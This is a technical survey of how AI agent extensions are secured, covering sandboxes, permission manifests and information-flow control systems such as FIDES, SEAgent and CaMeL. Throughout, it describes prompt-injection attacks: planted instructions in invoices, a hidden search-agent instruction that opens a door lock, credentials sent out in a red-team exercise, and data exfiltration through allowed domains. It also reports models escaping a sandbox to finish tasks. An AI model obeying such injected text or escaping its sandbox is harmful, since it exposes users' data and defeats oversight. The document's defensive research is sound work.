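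SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the action happens only when a request calls for it. In a set of hand-labelled skills, SkillScope detected 472 over-privileged actions, counted separately for each task, and missed another 35. Rewriting the skills reduced the 472 to 54. All 249 legitimate tasks still succeeded, compared with only 144 when the researchers simply deleted the suspicious actions.

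This is the best trade-off between safety and usefulness in the three studies, but it depends on the model's cooperation because the new restrictions are sentences in the skill's own SKILL.md file. Even where SkillScope splits a script into separate parts, the model has to follow instructions about which part to run. Wu and colleagues report that some restrictions failed because the agent overlooked them among the surrounding text. Their tests used unwanted actions already in the skills and included no attacker trying to talk the model out of the new restrictions.

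### Whether models choose the narrowest skill

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models keep to written limits. This also matters for manifests, because when a user has installed both a narrow skill and a broad one, the model's choice between them can determine which permissions apply.

The benchmark covers email, online shopping and file management, with 20 skills for each. Every skill has a privilege level from 0, which only allows observation, to 4, which allows bulk or administrative actions. The models see ordinary descriptions and not the levels. For a request *q*, the correct skill is

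s*(q) = arg min ℓ(s), over all s in Γ(q)

where Γ(q) is the set of skills that can do the job and ℓ(s) is a skill's privilege level. In other words, the model should pick the least powerful skill that is sufficient.

Ten models each handled 600 such requests. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.7% for GPT-5.4, and the models almost always failed by choosing an overly powerful skill. They failed only 3.3% to 16.7% of the time when the request was fairly explicit about the level of authority needed, but 75.3% to 87.3% of the time when its wording suggested a broader scope than the task needed.

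In a second test, Li and colleagues assigned the skill, provided its full document, including its limits, and asked the model to choose tools for 1,543 requests. Failure rates ranged from 45.2% to 66.6%. Rates were much higher when a broader tool needed fewer inputs, reaching 97.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4 failed on 96.0% of requests near the limit of a skill's permitted scope.

The second test probably exaggerates the problem, because it counts any tool outside the reference set as over-privilege, even one no more powerful than the correct tools. In the first test, the prompt contained no instruction to use as little privilege as possible, so the results describe default behaviour. Even so, failure rates this high are a good reason not to rely on a skill's text to restrain the model. Li and colleagues conclude that software outside the model must enforce the limits.

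SkillScope's much better results may be due to its more specific restrictions. Each one concerns a single action and the requests that justify it, whereas a FORTIS skill document describes a general scope that the model has to apply itself.

### Whose power a tool call uses

The main objection to giving each extension its own powers is that a skill consists partly of written instructions, which the model carries out with its own tools. The harness may therefore have no reliable way to tell whose powers a call is using.

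Hardy's compiler had authority from two sources and couldn't specify which one it was using. A model may be working from the user's request, the harness's standing instructions, several skills and a dozen files. When it calls the mail tool, the call contains a recipient and a message but doesn't identify the text that prompted it. The harness could require the model to name the responsible skill in each call, but an injected instruction could tell the model which name to give.

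SkillGuard checks each call against one list for the whole session, which combines default permissions, the manifests of loaded skills and the user's approvals. If an email skill and an invoice skill are both loaded, a call that the invoice skill prompted could apparently pass because the email skill declared the permission it needs.

One reply is that the harness can limit an action without knowing what prompted it. Xia and colleagues describe a pattern in which the harness considers both a skill's stated needs and the rules set by the user, the workspace and the platform, and sets the scope and duration of any permission. A skill that declares a need for the mail tool gets access only if those rules allow it.

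An example from GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, shows why an extension's declaration shouldn't decide what it is allowed to do. A skill for converting images includes one conversion script but can request advance approval to use the shell, which would cover far more than that script. A stricter policy could approve only the script in advance and require the user's approval for everything else.

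Host policy works only if it covers every route to a resource. When Xia and colleagues applied their architecture to two harnesses, Deep Agents and Hermes Agent, the checks revealed a shell route that the rules for file tools didn't cover. Denying a skill the file-writing tool achieves little if the model can write the same file through the shell. A session-wide policy must also grant every power the user's legitimate work requires, so a malicious skill can still misuse those powers.

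A more complete answer is to give the skill its own agent. Claude Code lets users choose the skills and tool permissions of subagents, which are separate agents that handle part of a task. If a subagent loads only the invoice skill and has only the tools that skill needs, the harness doesn't have to work out which skill prompted a call, because every call comes from an agent with the invoice skill's powers. This is much closer to a capability system than a manifest checked against a shared session is, although none of the three experimental systems tested it.

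The objection therefore applies most strongly to harnesses that load many skills into one context and try to assign powers afterwards. Using separate agents avoids much of the problem but adds work, because the main agent has to decide what to pass to each one and what to do with the answer.

### The invoice skill's powers

Under SafeHarness, the invoice skill would share the session's tokens, including any token for mail. SkillGuard could give the skill a manifest that allows only reading the invoice folder and running the script. It could then block or question an attempt to send mail, as long as no other permission in the session covered that action. SkillScope would find nothing to restrict in a benign version of the skill and, like the marketplace gates, would miss a sentence that a supplier planted later.

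A design closer to Hardy's would run the skill in its own agent with read-only access to the invoice folder and permission to run the bundled script. A sandbox would keep the script from reaching other files or the network. The agent could return a table but would have no shell, mail tool or web access. If a supplier's PDF contained an instruction to send the table to an outside address, the agent could not carry it out.

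Suppose the user asks for the table to be sent to an accountant. The harness could delegate to the skill's agent a mail capability limited to one message to the accountant's address, and revoke it when the task ends. This would prevent a planted instruction from redirecting the message, which a general mail permission would allow. The protection depends on identifying the accountant's address correctly, and if the model takes it from an invoice, the supplier may be able to choose the recipient.

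The supplier can also do harm within these limits. A planted instruction might cause the skill's agent to change an amount or a due date, and the accountant would receive a false table through a permitted use of the mail capability. It might also cause the agent to copy an instruction into the table. The main agent, which still has full access to the user's email, would then read that instruction.

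## Confining extension code in a sandbox

Running the invoice skill in its own agent protects the user's other files only if something stops the bundled script from opening them. A manifest alone can't do this, because once the script starts, it requests files and connections from the operating system without going through the harness. A sandbox applies its limits at the operating system level, so they hold regardless of what the script contains or what led the model to run it.

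### How the limits work

According to Anthropic's documentation as of 21 October 2026, Claude Code runs the model's shell commands in a sandbox built with Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux. If a command runs the invoice script, the operating system checks the path of any file the script tries to write. By default, the script can write only to the working folder and a temporary folder. It can read almost the entire computer, including files that hold passwords, unless the user blocks those paths.

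To limit network access on Linux, the script runs in a separate network environment with no connection to the outside. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks direct connections. On both systems, the script can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy compares the name of the requested host with a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. Any program the script launches, such as a PDF converter, inherits the same limits.

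The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that without network limits, a compromised agent could send out the keys that give access to other computers, and that without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. An agent can escape by editing a file that another program later runs with full access. For this reason, NVIDIA's AI Red Team wants harnesses to block writes to configuration files in any location.

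Harnesses differ in which files their sandboxes protect. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to a project's skills folder and to the settings that define hooks and MCP servers. Cursor's sandbox also protects its settings files, but Cursor's August 2026 documentation lists the skills and rules folders as writable. A sandboxed script could apparently rewrite a Cursor skill, and the model might follow the new instructions in a later session, using tools the script couldn't access.

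### Four kinds of boundary

A sandbox can be a set of operating-system restrictions, as in Claude Code, but there are heavier and lighter alternatives.

| Boundary | What it isolates | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | A process and the programs it starts, on the user's own system | Little delay, but some tools fail and rules need upkeep |
| Container | Processes with their own files and network settings, usually sharing the host's kernel | Start-up time and an image to maintain |
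| Virtual machine | A complete operating system with its own kernel | Booting a second system, and less visibility from outside |
| WebAssembly | A module that can use only its own memory and the functions its host supplies | Code must be compiled for it and can't launch ordinary programs |

The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls access to files, memory and devices. Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in it can let code escape from a container. An attacker in a virtual machine must also get through the software that separates the virtual machine from the host.

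Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* compares the first three boundaries, each of which Anthropic uses in a different product. Code in the claude.ai chat service runs in a temporary container on a server, where it can't reach the user's computer. Claude Code uses operating-system restrictions because a coding agent needs the user's files and programs. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, uses a virtual machine because its users often can't judge whether a shell command is safe.

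The virtual machine caused practical problems. At first the whole agent ran inside it, so any failure at start-up left Cowork unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept code execution inside. Companies also found that the boundary containing the agent prevented their security software from monitoring activity inside it.

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs, first developed for web browsers. Of the four approaches, it is the closest to the capability systems of early operating systems. An invoice parser in this format could receive a function for reading one folder and none for opening connections. But a script that calls other programs through the shell would need rewriting, so the format suits new extensions better than existing ones. As of 19 November 2026, Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code compares the other three approaches but omits WebAssembly.

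### One boundary or many

Harness designers must also decide how much to put in each sandbox. The narrowest option is one sandbox per extension. Visual Studio Code offers this for local MCP servers, and its *MCP configuration reference* describes how users on macOS and Linux can give each server its own file rules and allowed domains. If a server needs more access, Visual Studio Code's *Extending agents with MCP servers* recommends widening the rules for that server alone. Giving a browser server web access then doesn't also give it to an invoice server. However, someone has to write and maintain each set of rules, and skills are harder to confine this way because the model carries out their instructions through a shared shell.

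Using one sandbox per session is simpler than using one for each extension. A user can run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which applies operating-system restrictions to a whole process. The sandbox then also confines file tools, MCP servers and hooks, but every extension gets all the access that any part of the session needs. In Claude Code, even an invoice skill with its own subagent gets this access, because subagents use the main session's sandbox configuration.

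A harness could instead keep one sandbox per trust tier, with strict rules for unvetted extensions and looser rules for certified ones. This needs fewer sets of rules than a sandbox for each extension, but extensions from unrelated developers would share a sandbox, and a malicious one could alter another's files. The vendors' guides describe no sandbox of this kind. In Codex, Vaughan's separate sessions for trusted and untrusted plugins are similar, since each session can have its own permission profile, a named set of file and network rules. Separate sandboxes seem worth the effort for local servers and hooks, but a boundary around the session is more realistic for skills, at least while harnesses load them into one context.

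### What harnesses confine by default

Four widely used harnesses have quite different defaults. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Permissions* describe Codex, and GitHub's *Using local sandboxing* describes Copilot CLI. Cursor's defaults are described in its *Terminal* page and its page on run modes, which Tech Dev Notes (2026) mirrors.

| Harness | Date of documentation | On by default | Network access in the sandbox by default | MCP servers |
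|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 21 October 2026 | No | New domains need approval | Outside |
| Codex | 7 June and 2 July 2026 | Yes | Off | Outside, under separate controls |
| Cursor | 10 May and 26 June 2026 | Yes, for shell commands | Built-in list plus the user's own | Outside |
| Copilot CLI | 24 November 2026 | No | Internet on | Local servers can run inside |

The documentation describes no difference in how these sandboxes treat first-party and third-party code. The limits depend on how the code starts. If the model runs a skill's script through the shell, the script has the same limits as a command the model wrote itself. If a Claude Code plugin runs the same script from a hook, the script has the user's full access. Local MCP servers and the background monitors that plugins can add also have full access.

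With the sandbox on, a stranger's hook can do things that the harness maker's own shell tool can't, which is nearly the reverse of tiered trust. Claude Code's built-in file tools also run outside its sandbox, but they are Anthropic's code and each call goes through permission rules. Visual Studio Code asks users whether they trust an extension's publisher, but that decision is separate from the sandbox. According to Visual Studio Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, as of 5 December 2026, it controls whether the extension can be installed and run.

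Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine because they were harder to audit there, they broke when the machine updated, and some needed to reach databases on the user's computer. It now treats them like any other software that a user chooses to install. That is reasonable for a server from a known company, but it gives one from an unknown developer access that a sandbox would have blocked.

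Sandbox coverage has been widening. When GitHub (2026) released Copilot's sandboxes as a public preview on 2 June, local sandboxing focused on shell commands. By November, local MCP servers could also run in the sandbox. OpenClaw, an agent harness that can run Codex, says that when its sandbox is active, it disables the user's MCP servers and app-backed plugins in Codex by default, because they would run outside the sandbox. Coverage is narrower in Zed, a code editor. According to its documentation of 30 July 2026, Zed applies sandbox limits to its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools but not to extensions or external agents.

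Defaults also determine what happens when a sandbox can't start. Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has chosen a stricter setting. Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the selected policy, and Cursor on an unsupported Linux kernel asks for approval before running one. Refusing is safer, but it can make the harness unusable on some machines.

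Most of these products also let a command leave the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code's model can ask to run it again outside, and in the ordinary mode the user must approve the request. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user could defeat this arrangement. It also reports that its models have sometimes escaped a sandbox just to finish a task. A strict setting in Claude Code prevents it from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox.

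### What the measurements cover

Vendors mostly measure how often a sandboxed agent interrupts its user. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This matters because users had been approving about 93% of prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as they saw more of them. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, a figure repeated in The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Cursor enhances agent security with sandboxing on macOS, Linux, Windows* (2026).

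Neither figure comes with a sample size, a list of tasks or an explanation of how the groups were comparable, and one counts prompts while the other counts stops. Fewer prompts could make users safer if they read the remaining ones more carefully, but the vendors didn't measure that. Anthropic calls the operating-system sandbox low-latency and lists a full boot as a drawback of a virtual machine, but gives no times for either.

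The closest thing to a security test is an exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that mixed ordinary setup steps with an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access work in such a case, because the instruction came from the user and so the model's other defences didn't flag it as suspicious.

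The conclusion is plausible, but Anthropic reports no matching runs with those limits in place, so the exercise doesn't show how much of the danger a particular sandbox configuration would remove. Claude Code's defaults might not have been enough, since sandboxed commands can read credential files and a user who has already been fooled might approve the new domain. Blocking access to the credential files and refusing unlisted domains without asking the user would give much better protection.

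Another defence is to keep real credentials out of the sandbox. Copilot CLI gives sandboxed commands placeholder credentials for GitHub, and a proxy replaces them with the real ones only on requests to approved destinations. A malicious script in the sandbox can then steal only the placeholders. This protection doesn't cover commands that a user approves to run outside the sandbox, because they receive the ordinary environment.

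### Data can leave through a permitted route

In one disclosed failure, an attacker obtained a user's files even though Claude Cowork's virtual machine worked as designed. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service, so the network filter allowed traffic to it. Hidden instructions in a file led the agent to upload other files to the attacker's account on that service. The filter checked only the destination, so it did not block the upload.

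Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts requests to the service only if they carry the session's own token. It also now recognizes that allowing a domain grants access to every function available there, including uploads to other people's accounts. This applies to github.com, which Cursor's built-in list allows and which Anthropic names as a possible route for stolen data. OpenAI likewise warns that its domain rules limit where traffic can go but do not establish that an allowed destination is trustworthy.

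A malicious program may also be able to evade domain filtering by disguising its real destination, because Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the host name the program supplies and doesn't inspect the encrypted traffic. For users who need stronger protection, Anthropic suggests a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

Other failures concerned timing. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, it read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a hook in those settings ran immediately. Claude Code now reads and runs such settings only after the user accepts the folder as trusted.

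### What the invoice script can still do

Suppose the invoice script runs in a strict sandbox that gives it read-only access to the invoice folder, lets it write to a temporary folder and blocks network connections. A malicious version can't change or delete the original invoices, send them to an outside server or open the user's tax returns. It also can't edit a startup file to make itself run again later.

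Under the default rules in Claude Code and Cursor, a sandboxed script can read a user's tax returns but can't freely send them anywhere. Copilot CLI's sandbox blocks most of the home folder but leaves the internet open, so a script could send out any invoices it can read.

Even the strict sandbox has to let the script print text, because the model receives the invoices that way. The script could print false amounts or an instruction addressed to the model. With looser file rules, it could also print the tax returns. Once the text is in the model's context, the mail tool can send it, because that tool works outside the sandbox with the user's permission. The sandbox also doesn't stop a malicious instruction in SKILL.md or a sentence planted by a supplier, because neither depends on the script opening a forbidden file or connection.

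## Letting privileges depend on the data involved

The invoice script's output can leak by email without either the script or the mail tool exceeding its permissions. The harm comes from combining them, which a fixed trust tier for each extension doesn't account for. Model Context Protocol (2026) likewise notes that the risk of an email search tool depends on the other tools in the session. Data theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta, and a user can assemble it from extensions that each passed review.

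A harness could instead leave the mail tool available until the agent has read something that makes sending mail dangerous. The main method is information-flow control, which labels data and checks the labels before each action.

### Labels and the check before a call

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records whether its source is trusted. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that work across several requests, traces the first to Bell and LaPadula's security model and the second to Biba's. In Biba's model, it explains, untrustworthy data must not influence actions that need trustworthy inputs.

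Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply both labels in FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and confidentiality can be a set of permitted readers. When data are mixed, the result is untrusted if any input was, and only people who could read every input may read it:

(T, {A, B, C}) ⊔ (U, {B, C, D}) = (U, {B, C})

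The symbol ⊔ stands for this combination. The simplest version of the system gives each output the combined label of everything the model has read, because it is hard to tell which parts of the context influenced the output.

Two rules then govern tool calls. The trusted-action rule allows a consequential call, such as a bank transfer, only if the call and its arguments are trusted. The reader rule allows a call to send data out only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

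Suppose a user asks an agent to email a payment summary to an accountant, and the harness applies both rules. The same mail tool is available in one sequence and not in the others:

| | Agent reads the ledger | Agent reads the ledger and a supplier's invoice | Agent reads the ledger and a salary file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the added file | None added | (U, {user, accountant, supplier}) | (T, {user}) |
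| Combined label | (T, {user, accountant}) | (U, {user, accountant}) | (T, {user}) |
| Email to the accountant | Allowed | Refused by the trusted-action rule | Refused by the reader rule |

The reader rule also catches mistakes that involve no attacker. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an agent answering Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex sales figures, and Marco has asked Alex about them but isn't allowed to see them yet. A reply based on both messages has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. The agent could send it if Priya had copied Marco on her message.

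### Mandatory access control over a graph

FIDES labels data, while SEAgent, the system presented in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), labels the components that handle data and records how information moves between them. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which a central set of rules binds every agent.

The SEAgent paper defines privilege escalation as any action outside T_q, the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil the user's request q. T_q is usually unknown in advance, so SEAgent approximates it with rules. The rules cover four routes to escalation: instructions planted in tool results, instructions planted in a document database, messages that turn a trusted agent into a confused deputy, and unauthorised actions by a third-party agent. SEAgent handles a fifth route, prompts from a malicious user, by keeping each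 user's context separate.

Every tool gets five labels:

| Label | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Local, external, physical | What the tool operates on |
| Action | Read, write, execute | What it does |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate, high | How much harm the operation could cause |
| Integrity | Trusted, unfiltered | Whether its output might contain malicious text |
| Privacy | General, personal | Whether its output contains personal data |

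Databases have integrity and privacy labels, and agents have only an integrity label. As the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph with an arrow for each transfer of information. Before a tool runs, it looks in the graph for paths that a policy covers. The main policy against planted instructions is:

deny *tool A → … → tool B* if A is external and unfiltered, and B writes or executes with moderate or high sensitivity

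A second policy stops highly sensitive personal data from reaching the email tool. The remaining two stop unfiltered databases and unfiltered agents from triggering any tool above low sensitivity. SEAgent tries the most specific policies first and allows the call if none applies. A policy can also prompt the user, who may block the action, allow it once or always allow that pattern.

In one of Ji and colleagues' cases, a user installs a web-search agent from an outside source. Hidden instructions in the agent make it send the household's lock agent a request to open the front door. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the lock agent does and would carry out the request. SEAgent detects the path from the unfiltered search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool, and blocks the call.

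After each request, SEAgent clears the agents' contexts and the graph. For the next request, a separate model selects relevant past items, and SEAgent restores them with their origins. An old web search therefore doesn't taint an unrelated task, and a planted instruction keeps its origin label if it is restored for a later request.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent's security on two benchmarks. On an extended version of InjecAgent, with 80 tools, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded between 7.2% and 80.0% of the time, depending on the category. On AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, they succeeded 39.1% of the time. With SEAgent, no attacks succeeded on either benchmark. IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates tools from one another, let 0.8% of attacks succeed on AgentDojo, but 43% to 55% on InjecAgent when poisoned documents reached its planner.

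The tests of usefulness used other benchmarks. On API-Bank, SEAgent called tools correctly more often than the undefended agent in tasks with one tool (74.7% against 70.3%) and with three or more (67.9% against 63.4%), but less often in tasks with two (71.3% against 79.3%). It wrongly blocked two tasks, in which the agent consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. In a multi-turn version with SEAgent's memory switched on, average correctness was 68.3%, against 73.0% without SEAgent. On a multi-agent benchmark, SEAgent completed slightly more travel tasks and clearly more mortgage tasks, and used about a third fewer tokens. Its policies were switched off for that test, so the results don't show how they affect usefulness.

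The perfect security score also depends on correct labels, and Ji and colleagues chose policies to match the types of attack they tested. These policies probably leave a gap for the invoice skill. Their criteria class a tool that reads files on the user's computer as local, but the main policy covers only external tools. An instruction in a supplier's PDF saved to the invoice folder could apparently trigger the mail tool without matching that policy. Users who notice the gap can add a policy for it.

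### CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Google DeepMind's CaMeL goes further and prevents the planning model from reading any untrusted data. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on Willison's earlier proposal to split an agent into two models. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison gives the example of a user who wants to send Bob a reminder and says that Bob's address is in the latest email.

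1. A privileged model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, it gives the email to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
3. The interpreter tags the address with its source and permitted readers. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they describe data and don't themselves give access to a resource, as Dennis and Van Horn's did.
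4. Before sending, a policy checks the tags. If the address isn't a known, trusted one, the harness can ask the user.

Because the program already exists, a planted instruction can't add a step to it, but it can change the address that the quarantined model returns. The tags are meant to detect that change.

Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", but say that prompt injection isn't fully solved, partly because users must write and maintain the policies. Later tests support both statements. In *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks, attack success rates stayed below 7% for CaMeL and a related defence, DRIFT, with several newer models. The standard attacks succeeded 50.4% of the time against one undefended model. However, *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the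 share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completes.

Ji and colleagues attacked CaMeL by changing a value in a correct plan. A homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door and said her ID was in a recent message. Text planted in the message replaced the ID, and the agent gave the attacker access. A policy accepting only trusted IDs would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the honest request, because the homeowner had chosen an untrusted message as the source.

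Garby and colleagues found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. The first occurs when a program changes a variable only if a secret condition is false. If the condition is true, the program skips that line, and CaMeL leaves the variable labelled public even though its value now reveals the secret. The second occurs because CaMeL retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of the secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with computer-checked proofs of its flow tracking. On the banking tasks, it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks.

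A third weakness affects the earlier suggestion to run the invoice skill in its own agent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no extra policies. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, and the researchers planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the planted instruction as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and also emailed the summary to an outside address.

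Their repair sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the repair. The repair reduced task completion, but by less for stronger models.

CaMeL also checks its policies only when it reaches a tool call, so it may do a lot of work on a plan before a policy blocks it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the program into a model of its possible paths and checks those paths before any tool runs. If a policy requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeLoT can reject a plan with no approval step and report the failing path to the planner.

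Planning everything in advance is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans average 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo, because they have to cover many possible states of the computer.

### Tool integrity

All of these systems control which calls an agent makes, but they assume that the tool does what it is supposed to do. The position paper *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) treats this as a separate security property called tool integrity, which requires the harness to confine every skill, plugin and script to its declared interface and documented behaviour. An image-generation skill that secretly reads the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers, violates tool integrity even if the agent called the skill for a good reason and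 with correctly labelled data.

Qu and colleagues define three other properties. Instruction integrity means that every action traces back to an authenticated user's instruction. Data flow integrity means that data reach only permitted destinations. Judgement integrity means that irrelevant manipulation doesn't change the agent's decisions:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here J is the decision, q the request, d the data and δ an addition that should not change the decision, such as self-praise in a paper. To argue that the four properties are sufficient, they divide an agent's work into reasoning, constructing a call and executing it, and assign at least one property to each.

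They rate CaMeL as fully enforcing instruction and data flow integrity but not the other two. The data flow rating looks too generous given the leaks Garby and colleagues found. For tool integrity, they find that static analysis and sandboxes are only partial solutions and suggest comparing a tool's monitored behaviour with its specification, much as Xu and Yan's gates do.

Even perfect tool integrity wouldn't make every skill safe. A skill's author normally writes its documentation, as with a manifest, so a "backup" skill openly documented as uploading all the user's files would satisfy the definition.

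### Who writes the labels

Labeling data takes a lot of work. Microsoft has built a gateway that adds labels to existing MCP servers, but for each tool a developer must specify the format of its results, write a function that labels them, and choose or write a policy. GitHub's server can supply its own labels. It marks content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as trusted. This is convenient, but it would mislabel a malicious file that somebody had copied into a private repository.

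An untrusted server can also supply false labels. Servers can already mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and the Model Context Protocol specification acknowledges that these hints may be false. A draft proposal by GitHub and OpenAI would add labels for trust and sensitivity, which would have the same problem.

Microsoft suggests that a harness can assume the worst by treating results from any tool that contacts the outside world as untrusted, and results from any tool that requires a login as private. This requires less knowledge of each tool but restricts the agent more.

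Software can also propose labels. Ji and colleagues compared a language model's labels for 80 tools with human ones and found high agreement overall (a Cohen's κ of 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but lower agreement on sensitivity (0.77). The model rated a web-navigation tool as low sensitivity, while the human rating was moderate because the tool could lead users to phishing sites. Rating sensitivity too low is more dangerous than rating it too high, since the researchers' policies rarely restrict low-sensitivity tools. IBM Research has proposed inferring labels from an agent's code, configuration and behaviour.

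For skills, *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) derives the sensitivity and trust origin of each input and output from the skill's header, instructions and scripts. It can then look for pairs of skills that are clean on their own but create a dangerous path together.

Labelling can be harder in practice than published results suggest. In the FIDES tests, 152 planted instructions succeeded against a basic agent without policy checks, and none did once the checks were on. But Costa and colleagues had labelled a field as untrusted whenever at least one AgentDojo attack used it, and a harness in ordinary use has no such list of future attacks.

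### When everything becomes tainted

An agent that reads one outside email in the morning could lose its mail tool for the day. In Costa and colleagues' tests without attacks, policy checks reduced the basic agent's completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks and from 93.3% to 20.0% on Slack tasks.

FIDES avoids some of this loss by hiding untrusted results from the planner, the model that decides which tools to call. The harness stores an invoice in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. A quarantined model can turn the invoice into a table, which the harness inserts into the email without the planner reading it. A policy can then require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message body, so the accountant gets the table and an instruction planted in the invoice can't redirect the email.

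Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the data. FIDES can limit the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an email requests a meeting, so an attacker has only one bit of influence over the plan. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) goes further and lets an agent that has read untrusted data keep the tools its labels still permit.

These methods recover only part of the loss. With checks on, FIDES completed 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks. A stronger model raised the completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so newer models may lose less. But FIDES blocked some tasks by design, including banking tasks in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

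Products are only beginning to offer this kind of control. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES for its Agent Framework in May. GitHub Copilot CLI has an experimental version that enforces policies for selected tools from GitHub's own server.

### When the skill writes the plan

The most serious objection to information-flow control as a defence against malicious extensions is that a skill is also a file whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow. Costa and colleagues treat system messages and tool descriptions as trusted, and Peters-Gill and colleagues let tool descriptions help determine the plan. If a harness also trusts the skill descriptions in its system prompt, a malicious skill can add its own step to the plan, and CaMeL will protect that plan from interference.

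The reader rule could still stop the agent from sending private data to a stranger, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the plan. Some policies don't include this protection. Microsoft's sample policy for a Teams messaging tool allows any message from a trusted context, on the assumption that the user has chosen to share the data. A malicious skill labeled as trusted would benefit from that exception.

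Labelling all skill text as untrusted would close the gap, but the trusted-action rule would then block every consequential action a skill recommends. A skill for paying invoices could no longer work, though one that only produces a table of them still could.

*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) sets a less drastic condition. Text from a skill may reach an operation that uses the agent's authority only if the harness has validated it for that operation, the user has consented to that type of use, or the text's origin is still known when the check runs. The paper finds that when current frameworks consider a skill's origin at all, they use it to grant access, not to deny it.

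*RuntimeTickets* (2026) assumes the attacker wrote the entire skill. Before the run, the harness fixes the recipient, a test the outgoing object must pass and a limit on how much can be sent in total. Every outbound connection then goes through a proxy. The skill can steer the model but can't change these terms. For the invoice skill, this would work much like the mail capability limited to one message to the accountant, with an added check on the table's format. A table with a false amount would still pass, unless the test could compute the correct amount from the invoices without relying on the skill.

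## Judging each action by user approval, automatic checks or model training

There is a good case for deciding whether an agent may send an email just before it does so, because only then can the recipient, the attachment and the user's request be checked together. A tool's manifest and the identity of its author reveal little about what a particular call will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears out old build output and recompiles a program. In one project, it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, with a different build file, it deletes the source code and its history.

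Users can't list every permission in advance because an agent's sub-goals change as it works, as Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. The decision on each action can instead fall to the user, to an automatic checker, or to the model itself, if its maker has trained it to refuse.

### MCP's consent rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) favours user approval. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. Harnesses should also ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them to the server, so that the user can spot any private data in them.

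These are recommendations. The protocol's overview is stricter and says harnesses "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But this "must" is in lower case, and Model Context Protocol states on the same page that such words have formal force only in capitals. It also acknowledges that the protocol can't enforce its consent principles.

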